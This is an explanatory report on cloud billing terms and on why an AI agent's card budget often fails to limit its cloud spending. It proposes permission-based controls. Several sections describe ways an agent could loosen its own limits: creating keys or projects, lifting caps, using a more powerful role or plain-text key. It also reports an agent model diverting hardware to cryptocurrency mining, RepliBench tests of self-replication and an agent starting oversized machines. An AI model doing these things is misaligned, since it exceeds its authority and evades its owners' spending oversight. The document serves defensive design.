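| | AWS | Google Cloud | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late charge | 1.5% a month | 1.5% a month, plus reasonable collection costs | 2% a month once payment is more than 15 days late |
| Suspension for non-payment | Immediately after notice | After any late payment | After at least 30 days' notice |
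| Risk to data | AWS may end the agreement after 30 days of suspension and need not keep the data | Google may end the agreement, and with it access to the data | Microsoft may delete the data if the problem remains 60 days after suspension |

Microsoft's late charge comes from the copy of its Customer Agreement on Law Insider, and its other two entries come from its Online Subscription Agreement. A legal maximum can lower any of the three rates. At 1.5% a month, interest on the Mexican bill would be about $1,235 a month, nearly seven times what the company normally spent on the service.

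Suspension is often the larger threat. If a company reverses a $10,000 charge run up with a stolen key, the provider may suspend the account that also runs its online shop. At the earlier example's profit of $400 an hour, 25 hours offline would cost as much as the theft. Closing the account doesn't end the debt, because AWS's and Google's payment terms continue to apply after the agreement ends.

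A formal dispute is usually safer than a chargeback. Google doesn't treat an amount as late if the customer disputes it in good faith before the due date, so that amount shouldn't lead to interest or suspension while Google reviews it. It makes sense to pay the ordinary part of the bill on time and dispute only the rest. AWS's agreement has no such exception and requires payment "without setoff or counterclaim", so the customer can't deduct what it believes AWS owes it.

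Google's exception suits customers who pay by invoice because, unlike those who pay by card, they have time to object before paying. Google had collected four card payments from the Brazilian tire shop in 31 minutes, hours before the owner disabled the API, so he could only ask for a refund.

Prepaid credit limits both the loss and the amount in dispute. A customer with $50 of OpenAI credit and no auto-recharge can dispute only about $50. But OpenAI already holds the money, and its *Service credit terms* rule out refunds except where the law requires them.

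If the two sides can't agree, a customer of AWS's US company has to use binding arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides instead of a judge, or small claims court if the claim qualifies. The arbitrator must follow the agreement, including the clause on unauthorized activity, and customers can't bring claims as a group. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* describes binding arbitration at OpenAI too. Google's older terms send disputes to courts in Santa Clara County, California. For a bill of a few thousand dollars, legal costs could easily exceed the amount in dispute, so most small customers depend on the support team.

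A provider may also decide that a small debt isn't worth pursuing. A customer can't rely on that, particularly if it needs the account.

### Where the law can override the agreement

Laws that a contract can't exclude override all of these agreements. Google's fees, for instance, are non-cancellable "unless required by law". The effect depends on the customer's country and on whether they signed up as a business or a private person. The law generally protects consumers more strongly than businesses, so a student like Wang may have arguments that a software company lacks.

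Some terms of AWS's agreement vary by country. For customers in the European Union, AWS's limits on liability don't cover gross negligence or willful misconduct. A customer there might argue that AWS was grossly negligent if its staff recognized a theft and let it continue for days. That would be difficult to prove, and the clause that makes the customer responsible for unauthorized activity still applies. In Australia, AWS gives consumers and small businesses at least 30 days' notice of changes that seriously disadvantage them, but this doesn't limit what they owe.

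None of the clauses described here requires a provider to offer a spending cap or to stop usage at a particular amount. A customer who wants that protection has to find a provider that offers it and then switch it on.

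## Whether an agent's card budget limits its cloud use

A company that gives an AI agent a virtual card with a $200 limit might assume that the agent can't cost it more than $200. The opposite view is that resources billed in arrears to an organization lie wholly outside the agent's card budget. The argument for it has three premises:

1. A per-agent card budget restricts only the payments that merchants submit to the card's issuer.
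2. To use a cloud resource, the agent needs a credential with the right permissions. It doesn't need to make a payment.
3. The provider charges the organization's account later.

If all three are true, the agent can use cloud resources all month without the issuer receiving any request, and the card's limit has no effect on how much the agent uses.

The third premise is the weak point because an organization's account needs some payment method, which could be the agent's own card. The issuer can then refuse the charge when it arrives, and the provider may stop the service. The second premise also fails for prepaid services, where the provider checks a balance as well as a credential. Whether "wholly" is right therefore depends on how the company pays for the agent's cloud use.

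### A role on an account paid by invoice

In a larger company, an agent usually works through a role, a set of permissions that a program takes on temporarily. The company gets a monthly invoice for everything in the account and pays it by bank transfer. The agent's cloud use would therefore be the same whether it had a card with a $200 limit, one with a $2 million limit or no card.

The provider can refuse a request because the role lacks a permission or because the account has reached a quota or a hard cap. But a company that pays by invoice can't get a hard cap from AWS or Google on the virtual machines its agent starts. AWS offers spend limits only to customers who use its new sign-up process, and in *Compare sign-up options* it tells anyone who needs "net terms" billing, where AWS sets up payment terms for a particular account, to use the older process. Google's spend caps don't cover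 virtual machines.

The maximum loss is the hourly cost that the quotas allow, multiplied by the hours until somebody stops the machines. If the quotas allow ten machines at $30 an hour each, the machines can cost $7,200 a day. If all ten start on 1 June and nobody notices until the invoice arrives on 5 July, the company owes about $245,000.

### The agent's own card on a postpaid account

Now suppose the company opens a separate cloud account for the agent and puts the agent's $200 card on file. At midnight on 1 June, the agent starts one machine that costs $30 an hour. The provider bills monthly.

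- The machine has cost $200 by 6:40 that morning.
- By the end of June it has run for 720 hours and cost 720 × $30 = $21,600.
- On 2 July the provider tries to charge the card $21,600, and the issuer declines.
- The machine has cost another $720 or more by then, because it kept running on 1 July.

The agent has used cloud services worth 108 times its card budget before the first charge. Until 2 July, finance would have seen the full $200 still available on the card. The company owes the full bill, and AWS could charge it to the company's main card if that card is on the same account.

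A quota could have prevented this loss. A machine at $30 an hour is typically a server with several AI chips, and providers often give new accounts little or no quota for those. If the quota is zero, the agent can't start the machine. If someone has already raised the quota to ten machines, the June bill could reach $216,000.

#### Threshold charging

Threshold charging makes the card limit much more useful. With a fixed threshold of $100, Google would charge the card after three hours and twenty minutes, and again after six hours and forty minutes. The issuer would approve both charges and decline the third after ten hours, when the machine had cost $300. In general:

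**use before the service stops ≤ card limit + current threshold + hourly cost × delay**

The delay covers the time the provider takes to submit the charge and the time it takes to stop the service after a decline. According to Google Cloud's *Resolve Cloud Billing issues*, Google may charge for some usage within 5 to 15 minutes. If Google stopped the machine an hour after the usage that triggered the failed charge, the total would be about $330.

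However, Google raises the threshold after each successful threshold payment. If the first $100 payment raised it to $500, the next charge would come after 20 hours and fail, with $600 already used. Customers can't fix the threshold at $100, so they can't know in advance how closely the card will limit usage. There is similar uncertainty at Nebius, which rents out hardware for AI. Its *How a billing threshold works* says the threshold depends on the account's region and currency, the number of services in use and the payment history, among other factors.

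Some providers don't charge a customer's card until the balance exceeds a typical agent's card limit. According to ClickHouse's *Payment thresholds*, the database company charges pay-as-you-go customers when they owe $1,000 and suspends service 14 days after a failed charge. An agent using $30 an hour would reach $1,000 in about 33 hours. The charge to its $200 card would fail, and another 14 days of use would add $10,080, for a total of $11,080.

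A larger card limit can increase the loss. With a $2,000 limit, the first $1,000 charge would succeed, and ClickHouse would raise the threshold to $5,000. The next charge would fail, and after the 14 days the total would be $16,080.

#### What a declined card stops

The time between a failed charge and suspension varies widely. Alchemy, which sells access to blockchain data through an API, tries the card when it issues the invoice and every 24 hours afterward. It suspends the account after three failures, which takes about two days, according to Alchemy's *Why did I get my account suspended?* Two days of use at $30 an hour would cost $1,440.

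Google says only that it might stop services after a declined payment. It may instead slow an overdue account or block it from creating projects and raising quotas. Those restrictions would keep the agent from expanding its cloud use, but a machine already running could continue to cost money.

If Google suspends the billing account, it stops every service in every project linked to that account, including Gemini API calls the customer has already paid for with prepaid credit. If a company uses the agent's $200 card for a billing account with ten projects, one agent's overspending could stop service in all ten. It is therefore better to put the agent's card on a billing account that pays only for that agent's use.

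Under AWS's agreement, customers remain responsible for any fees incurred while their account is suspended that AWS decides to bill. AWS may choose not to bill those fees unless it reinstates the account.

### Prepaid credit

If the agent's card buys credit in advance, the card issuer can decline the purchase before the agent uses anything. Without auto-recharge, the loss is limited to the credit already bought, plus a small overshoot.

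With auto-recharge, the card limit determines how much the agent can spend. Suppose the agent uses $20 of credit an hour, its card has a limit of $200 a month, and the account buys $50 of credit whenever the balance falls below $10. The issuer approves four purchases and declines the fifth, so the agent stops after about ten hours, when it has used $200. Auto-recharge adds little risk here because the issuer must approve every purchase.

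The protection depends on the card and the account staying as they are. If a colleague adds another card and auto-recharge uses it, the agent's card limit no longer caps its spending. Google lets customers who meet its criteria move from prepaid to postpaid billing for the Gemini API, and automatically refunds their unused credit when they do. After that, the agent's calls create a debt.

Google Cloud's prepaid credit covers only the Gemini API, so the card would limit an agent's Gemini calls but not its use of virtual machines. An agent that can start virtual machines in the same project can still use $21,600 worth of machine time in a month.

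### A new account that the agent opens

An agent without access to the company's cloud account could open one of its own. On 30 April, Cloudflare (2026) began letting agents do this through Stripe Projects, a tool from the payment company Stripe. The user signs in to Stripe, which confirms their identity to Cloudflare. Cloudflare then creates an account and returns an API token that the agent can use to publish a website. The agent can also buy a domain name and start a paid subscription. The user has to accept Cloudflare's terms, but doesn't have to visit its website or enter a card number there.

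For paid services, Stripe gives the provider a shared payment token in place of the customer's card. According to Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent*, each token has a maximum amount and an expiry date, works for only one seller, and can be revoked at any time. By default, Stripe limits an agent to $100 a month per provider.

That limit applies to each provider separately, even when the customer sets what Stripe calls a global limit. In Stripe's example, three providers with a global limit of $100 can charge $300 in total. Stripe lists more than 60 providers, so the default would allow over $6,000 a month if an agent signed up with all of them. A customer who wants to cap the total at $300 has to divide it among the providers in use and set a limit for each, leaving nothing for the rest.

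#### Plans and metered use

The token works best for purchases with a known price. Lahtinen (2026), in *Your agent can now provision Prisma Postgres through Stripe*, describes how Prisma, which hosts databases, checks a plan's price against the token's limit before upgrading a customer. With the default limit of $100, an agent could buy the $49 plan, but Prisma would refuse the $129 plan before changing anything.

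The $49 plan also has metered charges for use beyond its allowance. Lahtinen says these count against the same limit, so total spending "can't quietly climb past the number you set". He works for Prisma and knows its billing system, so this is good evidence about what Prisma can collect. He doesn't say whether Prisma cuts off the database when the metered charges reach the limit. If it doesn't, the agent can still use more than the token's limit covers.

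Lago, which makes billing software for companies that charge by usage, is clearer about the timing. According to Lago's *Shared Payment Tokens*, its software reads the token only when it collects an invoice, and Stripe then accepts or rejects the payment. If an agent with a $100 token runs up $500 of metered use at a company that bills through Lago, the token doesn't block any of that use during the month. The $500 payment fails afterward, and Lago treats it like any other failed payment.

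The result is worse for the customer if the seller already has another payment method on file, because Lago then charges that method and ignores the token. In the example, the full $500 would go to the company's ordinary card, although the agent's limit was $100. The feature is still in public preview, so Lago may change this. For now, a company relying on a token should check which other cards the seller has.

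Stripe designed the tokens for purchases where the agent's software knows the total and sets the maximum to match. With metered use, nobody knows the total until the use is over. The token can't count usage or stop it at the limit, so the provider has to do both.

### Software bought through a cloud marketplace

Other companies sell software on AWS Marketplace, and AWS adds the price to the customer's cloud bill. An agent whose role allows it to subscribe can buy this software without a card. A card budget is meant to control this kind of purchase, which has a seller and a listed price, but the card issuer never receives it.

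Suppose a manager asks an agent to compare three security tools, and the agent subscribes to all three through AWS Marketplace at $4,000 a month each. If it never cancels them, the company pays $144,000 over a year. Closing the AWS account doesn't automatically cancel Marketplace subscriptions, according to AWS's *Understanding unexpected charges*.

Long commitments carry the same risk. AWS offers discounts called Savings Plans to customers who commit to spending a fixed amount per hour for one or three years. An agent told to reduce the cloud bill might reasonably choose one. A one-year commitment of $20 an hour comes to $175,200, and AWS bills it until the term ends, even if the company stops the project the next day. A budget alert or a quick shutdown would recover little of that money.

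The provider can refuse a subscription or spending commitment only when the agent makes it, by checking the role's permissions. If the role allows these purchases, the maximum loss is the total price of everything the agent can subscribe or commit to. Accounts opened through AWS's new sign-up can't use Marketplace or Savings Plans until somebody turns on the full set of AWS features.

### The arrangements compared

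| Arrangement | Who can refuse | When | Maximum loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role on an invoiced account | The provider, because of a permission, quota or cap | At each request | Hourly cost allowed by the quotas × hours until someone stops it, or the cap plus overshoot |
| Agent's card on file, monthly billing | The issuer, after which the provider may suspend the account | After the month ends | A month of use, $21,600 in the example, plus use until suspension |
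| Agent's card on file, threshold charging | The issuer, after which the provider may suspend the account | When the unpaid balance reaches the threshold | Card limit + current threshold + use during the delays |
| Prepaid credit without auto-recharge | The provider | When the credit runs out | The credit plus a small overshoot |
| Prepaid credit with auto-recharge on the agent's card | The issuer | At each purchase of credit | Opening balance + card limit + a small overshoot |
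| New account through Stripe Projects | Stripe for payments, the provider for metered use | At a plan purchase, or when the provider collects | By default $100 a month per provider in payments, plus any metered use the provider allows beyond that |
| Marketplace software or a long commitment | The provider, because of a permission | At the purchase | The full price of everything the role can buy |

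An agent's card budget does not limit its cloud use on invoiced accounts or through marketplace purchases. Prepaid credit is a separate case because it isn't billed in arrears. The only postpaid exception is an account that charges the agent's own card. Even there, the limit may take effect a month late, and it restricts what the provider can collect more reliably than what the agent can use. Saying that postpaid cloud use is wholly outside the card budget is therefore a slight overstatement, but a company that assumes the card limits its cloud account makes a much bigger mistake.

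### What a card budget still does well

An agent without a credential for the company's cloud account can usually get paid resources only by buying them, so its card is the main limit on what it can get. If it buys prepaid credit from ten model providers with one $200 card, the total is still about $200. A cloud provider's cap can't limit spending across providers, because it covers only that provider's own services.

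Card limits are also easy to understand and set. Finance staff can create a card in minutes without understanding tokens or cloud regions, and cancel it without asking an engineer. Under threshold charging, a declined charge may warn them sooner than a budget alert would.

Companies can make card budgets more useful by choosing prepaid services where possible and keeping other payment methods off the agent's accounts. A $200 card limit then comes close to a real $200 budget. Stripe, which sells payment tools, still treats them as only part of the answer. It says agents that set up infrastructure need many of the same safeguards as agents that make purchases, including limited credentials, boundaries between environments and spending thresholds.

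### Permissions as the effective budget

An agent working inside the company's own cloud account already has a credential, and the credential's permissions set its effective budget. A role that can start only one small machine might cost at most $50 a month, while one that can start any machine in any region can cost as much as the account's quotas allow, regardless of the budget someone has entered.

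Caps and quotas limit the total only if the agent can't change them. Several ordinary permissions allow it to do so, directly or indirectly:

- **Creating keys.** An agent with a $50 budget at a model gateway can bypass it by creating a new provider key.
- **Creating projects.** A Google spend cap covers one service in one project, so a new project starts without one. AWS also lets a customer have some projects with spend limits and others without.
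- **Lifting caps.** Google doesn't allow anyone to edit or delete a cap while it is blocking usage. Someone with the right permission can simply lift it first.
- **Raising quotas.** Going from one machine at $30 an hour to ten raises the possible monthly cost from $21,600 to $216,000.
- **Upgrading the account.** AWS can't charge an account on its free plan, but the owner can move it to a paid one. InfoQ (2025) quotes a Reddit user who recommends restricting this permission, called `freetier:UpgradeAccountPlan`, in company test accounts.

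Stripe Projects has a similar weakness. The agent uses the same command-line tool as the user, and that tool has a command that sets the monthly limit. The command's entry in Stripe's *projects billing* mentions no separate approval. Stripe's support page tells users to run this command when a limit blocks a service. An agent that looks up the error could treat the limit as a fault and follow this advice, raising its own limit from $100 to $1,000.

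An agent can also gain access through something it creates. For example, an agent whose role can't start large machines might be able to write a function, give it a more powerful role, and have it start the machines. The ability to set permissions is therefore more powerful than any other single permission, and it deserves the closest control.

#### AWS's new setup

AWS's new sign-up process makes this problem more common by giving much of the permission work to coding agents. According to AWS, any application or code in a project can reach all of that project's resources by default. This is convenient for beginners, who often struggle with AWS permissions. AWS keeps projects separate unless the customer connects them.

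The agent can also keep its access for 90 days before someone has to approve it again. AWS's *Connect an AI coding tool* explains that the agent's credentials work for 12 hours and that a command then renews them. The command opens a browser window, but the user doesn't have to do anything in it. A machine at $30 an hour would cost $64,800 if it ran for those 90 days.

Help Net Security recommends that whoever later reviews the account check its permissions instead of assuming that a person chose them. This is especially important when a company switches the account to the full set of AWS features, because AWS keeps everything from the earlier setup. Permissions that an agent wrote in the first week could still apply when the project has a much larger budget.

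Only project owners can change a spend limit, and AWS lets users connect coding tools to projects that others have shared with them. A cautious company could therefore have one person own the project and set the limit, and connect the agent through a second user who is only a member. The member can still reach every resource in the project, but can't raise the limit.

### AI systems that acquire computing power

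An unexpected bill is one reason to control what an agent can use. Researchers also worry that an AI system might acquire computing power for purposes its owner didn't choose, such as running copies of itself. A card budget would do little to prevent that if the system could get the computing power without paying.

In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, which tests the abilities a model would need to copy itself onto new machines without human help. One part covers obtaining resources such as money and computing power. The best models could start machines at cloud providers but struggled with the identity checks that some services require of new customers. The strongest model tested was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, so the results probably understate what current models can do.

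An agent inside a company doesn't face those identity checks, because the company has already passed them. Stripe Projects extends this to new accounts. Lahtinen notes that a Stripe business account already ties the user's email address to a verified person, so Prisma can create a database account without a sign-up form. The agent gets past an obstacle that stopped the models in the tests, but the account belongs to a real person who can close it, and the payment limit applies from the start.

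The developers of ROME, an agent model, reported that during training it diverted hardware to cryptocurrency mining. An agent that misuses machines the company already runs makes no purchase, and if the company pays a fixed price for them, the bill may not change. Spending limits of any kind would not stop this. Monitoring what the machines do and blocking network connections that the task doesn't need would be more likely to work.

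The DN42 agent is a more ordinary case. It started five oversized machines with its owner's key while trying to do a task its owner had given it, and no card issuer had to approve them. This is weak evidence that agents seek computing power for themselves, but good evidence that a valid credential is enough to get a lot of it. A company needs the same controls whether an agent is doing its assigned task or acting for itself, because the role's permissions are the same.

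### A design that the agent can't loosen

A company can check cloud spending before it is incurred, which is the main advantage of a prepaid card. Goldstuck describes the dollar budgets in Amazon Bedrock Gateway as close to the controls that companies place on corporate credit cards. For machines, the company can build a similar check with a broker, a small program that starts machines on the agent's behalf. The agent's role can ask the broker for a machine but can't start one itself.

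The broker reserves money before each approval, as a strict model gateway does, but its worst-case cost is the hourly price times the maximum number of hours.

Suppose the budget is $200 and the agent asks for a $30-an-hour machine for four hours. The broker reserves $120 and starts the machine with a fixed shutdown time. If the agent then asks for a second machine at the same rate for four hours, the broker refuses, because only $80 remains. It could approve the second machine for up to two hours and forty minutes. If the agent finishes with the first machine after one hour, the broker counts the $30 as spent and releases the other $90.

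The hourly price has to include everything the machine can cost. Disks that remain after the machine is deleted keep adding charges, so the broker should delete them or reserve money for them. Outgoing traffic can cost more than the machine, as in the DN42 plan, so the broker should limit the connection speed or block traffic to the internet. A scheduled job separate from the broker should also stop expired machines, in case the broker fails while they are running.

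The rest of the design keeps the agent from going around the broker:

1. A person owns the project, the billing account and the caps. The agent has its own role and never works under that person's login.
2. The role contains only the permissions that the task needs. It can't create keys, projects or roles, change quotas or billing, subscribe to marketplace software, or make long commitments.
3. The central team applies a policy above the project that forbids the same actions. If someone later gives the role too many permissions by mistake, the policy still blocks them.
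4. Quotas and hard caps apply behind the broker, set somewhat above its budget, to limit the damage if the broker makes a mistake.
5. The agent's card is on no shared billing account, and the accounts it does pay for have no other card on file.

Some agents have to create roles because they build complete applications. In AWS, a company can limit these roles with a permissions boundary, which sets the most that an identity can do regardless of its other permissions. The company can let the agent create a role only if the agent attaches a particular boundary to it, and must forbid the agent to change or remove that boundary. A function that the agent creates then can't have more access than the boundary allows.

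The agent's role should also be narrower than a developer's. AWS warns on its security blog that developers' credentials often have broad permissions because a person's judgment is a safeguard, and that an agent using them acts at machine speed without that judgment. On AgentCore, every operation uses the role chosen for the agent's runtime, and the company can't narrow that role for a single run in the runtime's settings. An agent that handles both small and large jobs can request temporary credentials with fewer permissions for each job, or the company can set up two agents with different roles.

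Stripe Projects, like many other tools, writes service credentials in plain text to a file on the developer's computer. An agent with access to that computer could read a more powerful key than its own and use it, perhaps only because its own key had failed. Running the agent on a separate machine that holds no one else's credentials is safer.

A small team may not have time to build this design. A simpler version on AWS is a single project with a low spend limit. A person owns the project and shares it with the user whose login the agent uses. The project should contain nothing whose loss would seriously harm the company.

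Someone should test either version with the agent's actual credential by trying to create a key, open a new project, lift the cap, raise a quota, start a machine outside the broker and subscribe to a paid product. The provider should refuse each attempt. The test is worth repeating after every change to the agent's permissions, including changes the agent proposed.
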